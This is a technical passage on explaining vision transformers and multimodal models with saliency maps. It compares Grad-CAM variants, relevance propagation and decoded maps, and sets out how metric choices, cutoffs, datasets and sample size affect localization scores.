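$$\beta_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F_i^k}, \qquad s_i(c) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \beta_k^c F_i^k\Big).$$

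If the "ear" map has a weight of 0.5 and the "grass" map has −0.2, a position with responses of 4 and 1 scores 1.8. A position with only grass has a negative total, which is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative totals probably belong to other objects, and found that keeping them made localization worse. The target can be any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption.

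They also show that in one kind of network, Grad-CAM needs no gradient calculation. If the network averages its feature maps and sends the average to a linear head, the weights $\beta_k^c$ are just the head's own weights, up to a constant factor. A vision transformer with global average pooling has the same design. If we apply Grad-CAM to its patch tokens after the final normalization, the result is

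$$s_i(c) = \frac{1}{N}\max\big(0,\; w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_i^L)\big),$$

which is the decoded map without the constant $b_c$, with negative scores set to zero and the rest divided by $N$. If a benchmark of such a model finds that the two maps agree, this is no evidence for either of them.

### Why "Grad-CAM on a transformer" names several methods

The same method fails in a classifier that uses a class token. The patch tokens output by the last layer cannot affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Chefer and colleagues noticed this problem and built their Grad-CAM baseline from the class token's attention weights in the last layer instead, treating each head as one feature map. They describe this only as the best way they found.

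*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six places in each layer to take the features from: the normalized tokens that enter the attention step, the attention weights, each head's output, the normalized tokens that enter the MLP, the MLP's output, and the tokens that leave the layer. There are also two obvious ways to weight the features, by the average gradient over the patch tokens or by the gradient at the class token. A 12-layer model therefore offers 144 combinations, not counting the choice of whether to combine the heads before or after removing negative values.

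Wall and colleagues made many of these maps from one photograph of a terrier, using the same model and class each time. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. The middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. One photograph is enough to show that the choice of version matters, but not which version is best.

With token features, each of the 768 dimensions of the patch tokens serves as a feature map. The grid then shows where the tokens hold content that, according to the gradient, would raise the class score. With attention weights, there are only 12 feature maps, one for each head. The gradient sets the weight of each head, but the map can only highlight patches that at least one head attends to.

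Some versions of Grad-CAM on token features are nearly the same as a decoded map. One version weights all the tokens after the final normalization by the gradient at the class token. That gradient is the head's row of weights, $w_c$, so its dot product with a patch token is $w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_i^L)$, which is again the decoded score without its constant. The version that Chefer and colleagues used has much less in common with a decoded map. If a paper reports only that decoded maps beat "Grad-CAM", the comparison could be with either kind.

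The gradient map also depends on which output we differentiate. Wall and colleagues describe a CLIP method that differentiates a class's probability rather than its raw similarity score. The probability falls when another class's score rises, so features shared by "cat" and "dog" count for less.

Most papers do not report these choices. Wall and colleagues checked about 550 candidate papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Of the 175, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only a software library. Only 26 justified their version or relied explicitly on earlier work that had adapted the method to transformers. Some of the detailed descriptions still did not say which layer or tensor the features came from, what happened to the class token, or when the heads were averaged. The audit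 covers selected venues and examines only what papers reported, so it does not show that the published maps were wrong. But 17 of the 175 papers used Grad-CAM for quantitative analysis, where missing details make the numbers hard to interpret.

### Relevance propagation

Chefer and colleagues' own method starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class's logit and 0 at every other logit, then works backwards. In an ordinary layer, each input receives a share of the output's relevance in proportion to its positive contribution:

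$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{j'} (x_{j'} w_{j'i})^+}\, R_i .$$

Here $x_j$ is the input's value, $w_{ji}$ is the weight that connects it to output $i$, and the plus sign means we replace negative numbers with zero. This is a version of the layer-wise relevance propagation that Bach and colleagues used.

Skip connections need separate treatment because dividing relevance in proportion to each branch's value can produce huge numbers that would obscure the rest of the map. For example, suppose a skip connection carries a value of 1,000 and attention adds −999. If their sum, 1, has a relevance of 1, the branches get relevances of 1,000 and −999, which still add up to the correct total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the branches by their absolute size, which gives each about 0.5 in this example. They apply the same rescaling where the model multiplies attention weights by token contents,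 because the basic rule would double the total relevance there.

Every attention weight now has a relevance and a gradient, both with respect to the chosen class. The method multiplies the two, drops the negative products, averages over heads, and combines the layers much as rollout does:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\nabla A_l^k \odot R_l^k\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}_L\,\bar{A}_{L-1}\cdots\bar{A}_1 ,$$

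where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The class token's row of $C$ gives the map. A large attention weight now counts for little if changing it would not raise the class score.

Taking the product over layers helps only slightly. In Chefer and colleagues' tests, the full method's average overlap with human-drawn masks (intersection divided by union) was 61.95%. It fell to 59.93% when they used only the last layer, and to 59.88% when they used all the layers but left out the gradients.

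A map computed for a class may still depend little on that class. Chefer and colleagues observed that ordinary relevance propagation and several pixel-gradient methods gave nearly the same picture for different classes. We can check for this by making maps for "cat" and "dog" from a photograph that contains both. Chefer and colleagues' own maps differed clearly in such photographs. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended their approach to models in which image and text tokens attend to each other. LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP, two later gradient methods, also make a separate map for each class or text.

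### From a generated word back to the visual tokens

Because a multimodal language model such as LLaVA has no class token from which to read the answer, we start from the position that produced the word. A language model predicts each token at the position of the one before it. If the answer is "a cat", we therefore explain "cat" with the attention weights in the row for "a", since those in the row for "cat" help predict the next token.

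Let $q$ be the position that produced the word. A plain attention map averages its weights on each visual token over all layers and heads:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{q,i}^{l,k}.$$

Unlike an attention map from an image encoder, this map can change with the question and with the answer so far. But the model still computes the weights before it chooses the next word, so the map cannot distinguish "cat" from "dog" as candidates for that position. To make it depend on the word $w$, we multiply each weight by the gradient of the word's logit $z_w$:

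$$s_i(w) = \frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\alpha_{q,i}^{l,k}\,\frac{\partial z_w}{\partial \alpha_{q,i}^{l,k}}\Big)^+ .$$

Many papers call this Grad-CAM too, although it never averages the gradients into one weight per feature map. The papers in the audit most often take it from ALBEF, an older image-and-text model with separate attention from text to image. ALBEF uses the gradient of a score for how well the text matches the image, takes the map from one layer, and averages over both heads and words. Averaging over words gives a map for the whole caption, which can't be fairly compared with a decoded map for "cat".

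The choice of heads and layers can matter a lot. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the plain average combines 1,024 maps. Only a few heads follow the object closely, and the rest can blur it in the average. In an example from BLIP, another image-and-text model, Wall and colleagues found that the middle layers gave the most localized maps, while maps from later layers became diffuse or vanished.

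These formulas also miss indirect routes. A question token may pick up information about the cat in an early layer and pass it to position $q$ later, without $q$ ever attending to the cat patches. Rollout would include that route, but Abnar and Zuidema warn that it favours early tokens in models where each token can draw only on those before it. In LLaVA, the first of the 576 visual tokens can pass information to the other 575, while the last can pass it only to the text. Since the tokens run from the top of the image to the bottom, uncorrected rollout values will probably be too high near the top. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalizing for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

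### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of what it depicts. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero even when no token contains anything useful to that head. The weight can do little harm if it falls on a token from which the head copies almost nothing.

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.60 to a patch of blank wall and 0.05 to a cat patch. If the vector it copies from the wall has length 0.1 and the one from the cat has length 5, the wall adds a vector of length 0.06 and the cat adds one of length 0.25. The attention map's value for the wall is 12 times its value for the cat, although the cat adds about four times as much to the head's output.

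Rollout can make this worse. If a sink attends only to itself and every other token in a 12-layer model gives it 0.6 of its attention, each layer moves 30% of the remaining score to the sink after we mix in the skip connections. Only $0.7^{12}$, or about 1.4%, is left for all the other tokens. Chefer and colleagues saw something similar in the text model BERT, where rollout mostly highlighted the separator token and did not meaningfully show the evidence.

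Gradient weighting should reduce the problem, because changing the weight on a token has little effect if the head copies little from it. We can also remove the sinks before drawing the map, but the rule for finding them has to come from the model or from separate images. If we delete warm patches because they lie outside the cat's mask, we improve the map using the same mask we score it against.

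### Conditions of a fair comparison

We should make all the maps from the same trained model and the same image, at the same input size and, in a multimodal model, with the same prompt. The target can be the model's own word or the annotators' label, but it should be the same for every map that depends on a word. Rollout cannot take a target, so it is at a disadvantage on a photograph of a cat and a dog that would not show up on a photograph of one animal. Both kinds of photograph are useful, but we should report their scores separately.

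Post-processing can also change a map's score. Chefer and colleagues enlarge their patch grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores, and count everything above the map's mean as object. Selvaraju and colleagues draw boxes using a cutoff of 15% of the maximum. A single bright sink raises the maximum and could push the whole cat below that cutoff, though the same map might do better with a cutoff at the mean. Smoothing can remove stray patches, so applying it only to the decoded map would be unfair. We should either use the same interpolation, smoothing and cutoff for every map, or tune them for each map under the same rules.

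A fair comparison would also try the same number of settings for each method. Trying all 32 layers of LLaVA for the decoded map but only one default version of Grad-CAM would be unfair, even if we chose the layer on separate images. Choosing attention heads by how well they fit the masks also counts as tuning.

Methods also differ in cost, especially when we want maps for many words.

| Map | Depends on the chosen word? | Passes for the first word | Extra for another word |
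|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded map | Yes | One forward | No new pass |
| Raw attention in an image encoder | No | One forward | None, since the map is the same |
| Attention rollout in an image encoder | No | One forward, then matrix products | None, since the map is the same |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | One forward and a partial backward | A partial backward |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance | Yes | One forward, a backward for gradients and a backward for relevance | Both backward passes |
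| Covering one patch at a time | Yes | One forward, plus one for each patch | No new pass |

To make maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, decoding takes one forward pass, while Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and 1,000 partial backward passes. Covering each of 196 patches in turn takes 197 forward passes, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM as a substitute that needs much less compute.

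However, decoding sometimes takes a lot of computation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, turning logits into probabilities requires a score for each of 32,000 vocabulary entries. Doing this for 576 visual tokens at 32 layers, with vectors of 4,096 numbers, takes about 2.4 trillion multiplications, compared with roughly 4 trillion for the forward pass through the language model. Using raw logits for one word avoids nearly all of this computation, but it can rank the patches differently than probabilities do.

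## Choosing images and scoring maps against masks

A map's localization score depends on which photographs we use and on how we turn a grid of scores into a single number. Either choice can change which kind of map scores highest.

### What each dataset can test

| Dataset | Annotation | Size | Training overlap to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Segmentation | Mask of one labelled object | 4,276 photographs, 445 categories | Classifiers trained on ImageNet |
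| Pascal VOC 2012 | Masks for 20 classes | 1,449 validation photographs | CLIP models trained on web images |
| COCO 2014 | Masks for 80 classes | 40,504 validation photographs | Multimodal models trained on COCO |
| PartImageNet++ | Masks of object parts | About 100,000 photographs, 1,000 categories | Classifiers trained on ImageNet |
| RefCOCO | Phrases, each with the mask of one object | About 142,000 phrases, 20,000 photographs | Multimodal models trained on COCO or RefCOCO |
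| OpenImages V7 | Yes-or-no labels at single points | About 66 million points, 1.4 million photographs | CLIP models trained on web images |

Chefer and colleagues scored their relevance maps on ImageNet-Segmentation. Its categories come from ImageNet, so we can decode patches with a classifier's output head without translating class names. But each photograph has only one labelled object, so a map that highlights whatever stands out will score well. A good score is therefore not evidence that a map depends on the word we chose.

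Objects in ImageNet photographs also tend to be large and near the middle. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) drew the same central box on every photograph. In 52.5% of their ImageNet test images, this box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with a labelled box, which is the usual threshold for counting a box as correct.

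Pascal VOC and COCO have photographs with several labelled objects, so we can test whether a map depends on its word by scoring each word's map against the mask of the object it names. COCO is harder for every patch-based map because about 41% of its objects cover less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph 640 pixels wide to 336, which leaves such a square about 17 pixels wide, or slightly more than one patch. A low score on COCO may therefore come from the coarse grid rather than from what the visual tokens contain.

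PartImageNet++ has masks for parts such as wings and wheels. These are useful for decoded maps because a patch on a goldfinch may decode as "wing" rather than "goldfinch". The "goldfinch" map then seems to have a hole when compared with a mask of the whole bird. We can use a mask of the wing to check whether the "wing" map fills that hole.

RefCOCO pairs phrases such as "the man in the red shirt" with a mask of the person meant. Two similar datasets differ mainly in their phrases. RefCOCO+ annotators could not use location words such as "left", and RefCOCOg has longer descriptions. These datasets test whether a map can pick out one particular object, which is harder than finding its category. CLIP can score a whole phrase, but with an unembedding matrix we have to combine single tokens. Averaging the maps for "man", "red" and "shirt" may highlight every man in the picture and a red car as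 well.

For OpenImages V7, annotators answered whether a given point lay on a given kind of object. Points take much less work to collect than outlines, so the dataset can cover thousands of classes. We look up the map's score at each point and check whether the "yes" points rank above the "no" points. This is a weak test of how well the map follows the object's edges. Choe and colleagues made a smaller benchmark, with 100 classes and 5,000 test images, from OpenImages photographs that have full masks.

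An argument from Choe and colleagues also bears on which backgrounds to include. Suppose a model accurately scores each kind of patch by how strongly it indicates a duck. Water is visible in most duck photographs and the duck's feet are not, so water may be the better sign of a duck. If it is, no cutoff can mark the feet as duck and leave out the water. The map would then get the duck's outline wrong even though its scores were accurate, as with boats and water.

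As a remedy, they suggest training on more photographs of water without ducks. These photographs are also useful in a benchmark, because a "duck" map of an empty pond shows whether the map responds to the water. There is no object to outline, but we can compare the map's highest score with the highest scores from duck photographs. Feucht and colleagues made this kind of comparison on COCO, using equal numbers of photographs with and without the object. It tests whether a map can detect an object, but not whether it can locate one.

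### Overlap with the training data

A multimodal model may have trained on the photographs we plan to test it on. COCO's 2017 edition moved about 35,000 of the 2014 validation photographs into its training set, and LLaVA's training data draw on that set, so we can't assume that COCO 2014 validation images are new to LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5's training data also include RefCOCO phrases with box coordinates, so it was trained directly to connect these phrases to locations.

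For CLIP, the overlap is harder to check. Gandelsman and colleagues analysed versions trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images and captions from the web. Pascal VOC, COCO and OpenImages consist largely of photographs from Flickr, so LAION-2B may well contain copies of some of those photographs.

Training on a photograph and its caption doesn't teach a model the object's outline, so I expect it to inflate localization scores less than classification scores, but it could still make the right word more likely. It also affects all maps made from the same model, although perhaps not equally.

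Training on locations is a bigger problem. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* describes a training method that projects a hand-drawn box onto the grid of visual tokens. The method raises the probability of the object's name in every patch that overlaps the box and lowers it everywhere else. After this training, the model has partly learned to reproduce the annotators' boxes in its decoded map. A benchmark of the retrained model should therefore also report the original model's decoded map.

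### Scoring one small map

Take a 4 by 4 map in which the object covers the four central patches, shown in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
0.05 & 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.95\\
0.05 & \mathbf{0.9} & \mathbf{0.6} & 0.3\\
0.05 & \mathbf{0.4} & \mathbf{0.2} & 0.3\\
0.05 & 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.05
\end{pmatrix}$$

Three of the object patches have fairly high scores, but the highest score is in a background corner, as might happen with an attention sink. To compare the map with a mask, we choose a cutoff and mark every patch that scores above it as object. Let $TP$ be the number of object patches we mark, $FP$ the number of background patches we mark, $FN$ the number of object patches we leave unmarked, and $TN$ the number of background patches we leave unmarked.

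Pixel accuracy is the share of correct decisions:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}.$$

Foreground IoU, short for intersection over union, ignores the background that we correctly left unmarked. Background IoU treats the background as the thing to find:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{fg}} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{bg}} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP+FN}.$$

In a test with only object and background, mIoU is usually the average of the two.

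The mean of the 16 scores is 0.256. If we use it as the cutoff, we mark three object patches and three background patches, so $TP=3$, $FP=3$, $FN=1$ and $TN=9$. Accuracy is $12/16 = 0.75$. Foreground IoU is $3/7$, or 0.43, and background IoU is $9/13$, or 0.69, which gives an mIoU of 0.56.

Raising the cutoff to 0.35 removes the two patches that score 0.3 from the predicted foreground. Accuracy rises to $14/16 = 0.875$, foreground IoU to $3/5$ and mIoU to 0.72, although the map is unchanged.

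Average precision avoids choosing a cutoff. We lower the cutoff step by step from the top score and record two quantities at each step. Precision $P$ is the share of marked patches that lie on the object, and recall $R$ is the share of object patches that we have marked. Average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{l} P_l\,(R_l - R_{l-1}).$$

In the example, the object patches rank second, third, fourth and seventh. Precision at those ranks is $1/2$, $2/3$, $3/4$ and $4/7$, and each object patch adds a quarter to the recall, so the average precision is the mean of the four values, 0.62. mAP is the mean of average precision over images or classes.

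The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses only the highest point of the map. A map gets a hit if that point lies on an object of the right class, and the score is hits divided by attempts. The usual tolerance is 15 pixels, so a point just outside the mask also counts. Our map is a miss because its highest-scoring patch is in the corner, although the next three highest are all on the object.

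This makes the pointing game very sensitive to a single bad patch. It also doesn't measure how much of the object the map covers, since a map with one warm patch on a cat's ear counts as a hit. The tolerance is about one patch wide when patches are 14 or 16 pixels across, so we should state the image size we apply it at. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) used the pointing game on vision transformers together with insertion and deletion scores, which test how parts of the image influence the output.

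| Map and cutoff | Accuracy | Foreground IoU | mIoU | Average precision | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example map, cutoff at the mean | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.62 | Miss |
| Example map, cutoff at 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 | Miss |
| Constant map, nothing marked | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Undefined |
| Centre-weighted map, cutoff at the mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hit |

The constant map gives every patch the same score. If we mark no patches as foreground, its accuracy is 0.75 because three quarters of the picture is background. The example map has the same accuracy, so accuracy is nearly useless for small objects. mIoU is better, but it still gives 0.375 to a map that finds nothing. Foreground IoU is worth reporting separately because it is 0 for such a map, which makes the failure obvious.

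The scores also depend on how the software treats ties. If it marks patches at or above the mean instead of strictly above it, the constant map marks the whole image and its mIoU falls to 0.125. Ties are common in sparse decoded maps. Software that breaks them by position ranks patches partly by their location in the image, which can change the average precision.

### Where to put the cutoff

Chefer and colleagues report thresholding each map at its mean value to compute pixel accuracy, and they presumably use the same binary map for mIoU. Their average precision doesn't require a cutoff.

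We can threshold a map at its mean score without looking at a mask, but this favours some score distributions over others, even when the maps rank pixels identically. Suppose the object covers 10% of the picture and a map ranks every object pixel above every background pixel, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so we mark half the picture, and foreground IoU is only 0.2. A map with the same ranking but high scores on the object and nearly zero elsewhere could get 1.

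Squaring every score in the 4 by 4 map shows the same effect. The order of the patches doesn't change, so average precision and the pointing game stay the same. But the mean of the squared scores is 0.155, and now only the corner and three object patches exceed it, so mIoU rises from 0.56 to 0.72. Decoded maps can be drawn from logits or from probabilities, and the softmax tends to make a map more sharply peaked. A benchmark that uses the mean as its cutoff may give the more peaked map a higher score even when the ranking of the patches is the same.

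In Chefer and colleagues' results, mIoU and average precision rank two methods differently, which a single score would not show. Partial LRP, a kind of relevance propagation that stops at the last attention layer, had a higher mIoU than rollout (57.94% against 55.42%), but rollout had a very slightly higher average precision (84.76% against 84.67%). We can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the mIoU gap comes from the cutoff.

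The alternative is to tune the cutoff with masks. Choe and colleagues found that researchers had often done this without treating it as supervision, even though their methods supposedly needed no location labels. They studied weakly supervised object localization, in which a model learns from image labels alone and then has to show where the object is. One team had set its cutoff after looking at a few example pictures, and others had chosen settings by their scores on the test images.

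The baseline in that field was class activation mapping (CAM). It applies a convolutional classifier's output head at every position of the last feature grid, so it is the convolutional counterpart of a decoded map. Papers on five later methods had reported large gains over CAM. The reported score rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

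Choe and colleagues retested all six methods with the same amount of mask and box supervision. They divided each dataset into a training set with class labels, a small set with masks or boxes for choosing settings, and a test set. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method. Averaged over three datasets and three networks, CAM scored 63.8%, and the best later method scored only 0.2 percentage points higher.

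The cutoff explains part of the difference, but we can't attribute all of it to cutoffs, since the retest also changed the training settings and the earlier scores required a correct classification as well as a correct box. Some of the later methods spread their scores over more of the object, so a fixed cutoff (usually 0.2 after rescaling) produced larger boxes. When each method had its own best cutoff, the boxes were about equally good. None of the networks was a vision transformer, but the problem is in the scoring, so there is no reason to think that decoded maps are exempt.

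One defensible approach is to choose the cutoff on one set of images and report results on another, as Feucht and colleagues did with 128 random COCO images and 512 others. This shows how well the map would do for someone who had to fix the cutoff in advance.

Choe and colleagues instead report box accuracy at each method's best cutoff on the test images. This overestimates how well a method would perform in use, but every method gets the same advantage, and each uses a single cutoff for the whole dataset. Using each photograph's mask to choose its cutoff would be much worse, because it would hide any failure to distinguish clear detections from weak ones.

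The same caution applies to every setting that comes before the cutoff. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) proposes rescaling score maps using a percentile, which it selects on the separate labelled set from Choe and colleagues' protocol. *evaluate segmentation*, a script for scoring attention maps on Pascal VOC, makes a separate mask for each head. If we credited each photograph with whichever of 12 heads best fitted its labelled mask, we would be using that mask both to choose the map and to score it.

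### Boxes instead of masks

Boxes take less work to draw than masks, so many datasets have only boxes. The usual way to score a map against a box is to mark everything above the cutoff, find the largest connected region, and draw the tightest box around it. That box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5.

In our example, the cutoff at the mean joins the corner and the right-hand column to the object. The box then covers nine patches, only four of which are in the true box, so its IoU is 0.44 and it fails. With a cutoff of 0.35, the corner becomes a separate region if we treat patches that touch only diagonally as unconnected. The box around the other three marked patches then matches the true box exactly, even though the map missed one object patch. Box accuracy rises from 0 to 1, while foreground IoU rises only from 0.43 to 0.60.

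*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports a method whose box accuracy of 92.14% on CUB makes the dataset look nearly solved, but whose average IoU was 73.12%. Box accuracy also hides differences between bad boxes, because an IoU of 49.9% and an IoU of 1% both count as zero.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of Choe and colleagues' study, averages box accuracy over required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It considers all connected regions instead of only the largest, which is fairer in photographs with several objects. These changes reduce the problem but don't remove it. If masks are available, we should use them, particularly for decoded maps, which may have scattered warm patches that one box can't represent.

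### Baselines that never look at the picture

The centre-weighted map in the table gets a perfect score in every column because the object in our example is in the middle. If we move the object to a 2 by 2 block in a corner, the map's average precision falls to 0.25, the same as a constant map's. So in a dataset of centred objects, a map can score well by assigning high values to the middle, whatever the model has learned.

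Choe and colleagues measured how much of CAM's score such a map could get. Their version is a smooth bump of scores at the centre of every image:

| Map | ImageNet, box accuracy | CUB, box accuracy | OpenImages, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-weighted | 52.5% | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| CAM | 63.5% | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| Trained on the tuning images | 66.3% | 92.0% | 68.7% |

The centre-weighted map gets more than three quarters of CAM's score on every dataset. CAM scores 63.5% on ImageNet, but only 11 percentage points of that come from using the photograph. On CUB, with one of the networks, 66% of the random settings that Choe and colleagues tried did worse than the centre-weighted map. They suspect this is because every CUB photograph contains a bird, so the model can rely on the parts that distinguish one species from another.

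For the baseline in the last row of the table, Choe and colleagues trained a simple segmentation network directly on the images that the other methods had used for choosing settings, about five to ten per class. It beat CAM on all three datasets, so someone who wants to find objects and has a few masks for tuning should probably consider training on them.

Random marking is also a useful baseline, because without it a reader might take an mIoU of 33% for a weak but real result. Suppose the object covers 40% of the image and we mark half the pixels at random. Accuracy is 50%, foreground IoU is 0.29 and background IoU is 0.375, so mIoU is about 0.33. This changes little with the size of the object, and at 30% coverage mIoU is 0.32. In Chefer and colleagues' test, ordinary relevance propagation had an accuracy of 51.09% and an mIoU of 32.89%, about the same as random marking.

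The constant map's average precision equals the object's share of the picture, which is 0.25 in our example. A score well below that suggests that the map is inverted, with the background ranked first. If all 12 background patches outranked the four object patches, average precision would be 0.17. An average over many photographs can hide inversion, and the fraction of images in which the object outranks the background is a more direct check.

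As a baseline, Feucht and colleagues also build their verbalization lens from an equal number of random heads instead of the text-reading ones. Comparing the two versions separates what the text-reading heads contribute from what almost any projection of the visual tokens would show. A centre-weighted map can't do this, because it uses neither the model nor the photograph.

### Patches or pixels

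Scoring pixels instead of whole patches penalizes a map for the coarseness of its grid, and this penalty is larger than one might expect.

A decoded map could mark exactly the right patches and still get a low foreground IoU against the pixel mask, because an object's edges can cut through patches. With 16-pixel patches, a square object 100 pixels wide might cover five full columns of patches and 10 pixels of the column on each side, and the same for the rows. The best possible set of whole patches then has an IoU of only 0.81. For a square object 30 pixels wide that covers one full patch and 7 pixels on each side, the best possible IoU is 0.48.

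We can measure this limit for any dataset by converting each mask to the map's grid, enlarging it again, and scoring the result against the original mask as if it were a saliency map. If the converted masks score 0.70, a decoded map that scores 0.60 is quite close to the best its grid allows. Interpolation changes the limit a little, so we should enlarge the converted masks the same way as the maps.

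Per-patch scores need a rule for patches on the object's edge. Feucht and colleagues count a patch as part of the object at 10% coverage, which makes the object slightly larger than its outline, while a 50% threshold can delete a thin object completely. For example, a cat's tail 4 pixels wide that runs straight through a column of 16-pixel patches covers 25% of each one, so it counts as cat at the 10% threshold and as background at 50%. Per-patch scores are not directly comparable between models with different patch sizes, because the patch grid changes what each model is scored on. Per-pixel scores are better for that comparison, provided that we also report the highest score each grid allows.

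### Averaging over photographs

Papers use the name mIoU for several averages. We can compute an IoU for each photograph and take the mean, which gives every photograph the same weight. Or we can compute cumulative IoU by dividing the total intersection over the whole dataset by the total union, in which case large objects dominate the score.

Suppose one photograph has a large object, with an intersection of 90 patches and a union of 100, and another has a small object, with an intersection of 1 and a union of 10. Their IoUs are 0.9 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.5. Cumulative IoU is $91/110$, or 0.83. A map that finds large objects and misses small ones therefore scores much higher on cumulative IoU than on mean IoU.

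In datasets with many classes, the usual mIoU involves both pooling pixels and averaging scores. The evaluation code in Detectron2, an open-source library for object detection and segmentation, adds the pixel counts from all the photographs into one table of true against predicted classes, then computes an IoU for each class and averages them. Rare and common classes therefore count equally, but larger objects still dominate the score within each class.

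That code also gives each pixel to the class with the highest score, so it needs no cutoff between classes. We could score decoded maps the same way by assigning each patch to whichever of "cat", "dog" and "sofa" has the highest score there. Rollout can't be scored this way because it doesn't produce a separate score for each class. The background is a problem for decoded maps too, since no single word covers everything the annotators left unlabelled, so we would still need a rule for patches where every class has a low score.

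Chefer and colleagues don't say whether they pool pixels over all photographs or compute IoU for each photograph first. Anyone who repeats their test should therefore reproduce one of their baselines, such as rollout, with the same scoring code before treating a difference of a few points from their published mIoU as a real difference between maps. Comparisons within their table don't have this problem, assuming they scored every method the same way.

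Average precision can also be computed for each image separately or over the pixels of all images together. Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all test images into a single ranking. Suppose one map assigns 0.4 to the object and 0.1 to the background, and another assigns 0.9 and 0.5. Each map separates object from background perfectly, so average precision for each photograph is 1. In the pooled ranking, the second photograph's background (0.5) ranks above the first photograph's object (0.4), which lowers the score.

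To reduce this effect, Choe and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before pooling, but then even a map of a photograph where the model detected nothing must reach 1 somewhere. Pooling makes sense if we want scores to mean the same thing across photographs. If we only want to know whether each map ranks its own patches correctly, average precision for each photograph is a more direct measure.

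### How much could the sample matter?

A benchmark is a sample of photographs, so a small difference between two maps may be due to chance. The patches within a photograph are not independent. If the model confuses one patch of a sofa with a cat, it will probably confuse the neighbouring patches too. The right unit of observation is therefore the photograph, because treating 512 photographs with 576 patches each as almost 300,000 separate observations would make the result look far too certain.

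Suppose IoU has a standard deviation of 0.25 across photographs. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is then about ±0.02 with 512 photographs and about ±0.0075 with the 4,276 photographs of ImageNet-Segmentation. The pointing game needs larger samples because each attempt gives only a hit or a miss. For a hit rate near 50%, the interval with 512 photographs is wider than ±4 percentage points.

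To compare two maps, we should subtract their scores on each photograph and then find the interval for the average difference. Some photographs are hard for every map, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, then 512 photographs give an interval of about 0.009 either way, less than half the width of the interval for either map alone.

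Cumulative IoU and pooled average precision don't give each photograph its own score, so we can use the bootstrap to estimate how much they vary. We draw a new sample of the same size from the photographs, allowing repeats, recompute the whole score, and repeat this a thousand times or so. In COCO we should draw whole photographs rather than individual objects, because two objects in the same picture share a background, a model run and often the same mistakes. If we tuned the cutoff on a set as small as 128 photographs, it is also worth redrawing that set and choosing the cutoff again each time, since a different 128 might have led to a different cutoff.

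## Results for CLIP and image classifiers

Most published mask scores for CLIP and image classifiers come from ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 photographs. Contribution maps have usually scored higher on it than attention rollout and Grad-CAM, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the metric and the cutoff.

### The 2023 comparison on CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues compared their contribution map for CLIP with six older maps, which was probably the first comparison of this kind. For each photograph, they used the text "An image of a" followed by the true class name, applied a threshold, and scored the result against the segmentation mask.

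| Map | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Attention rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |

The contribution map has the highest score on all three metrics. It beats the second-place map by 7.0 points of mIoU and 3.3 points of average precision, which is too much to attribute to chance with this many photographs. Raw attention beats rollout on all three metrics, so tracing attention back through the layers didn't help here.

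The description of the experiment omits the CLIP version, input size and threshold. It cites Chefer and colleagues for the metrics and rival methods, so the threshold was probably each map's mean. A later paper attributes the same baseline figures to OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, but that attribution may be wrong for reasons discussed below.

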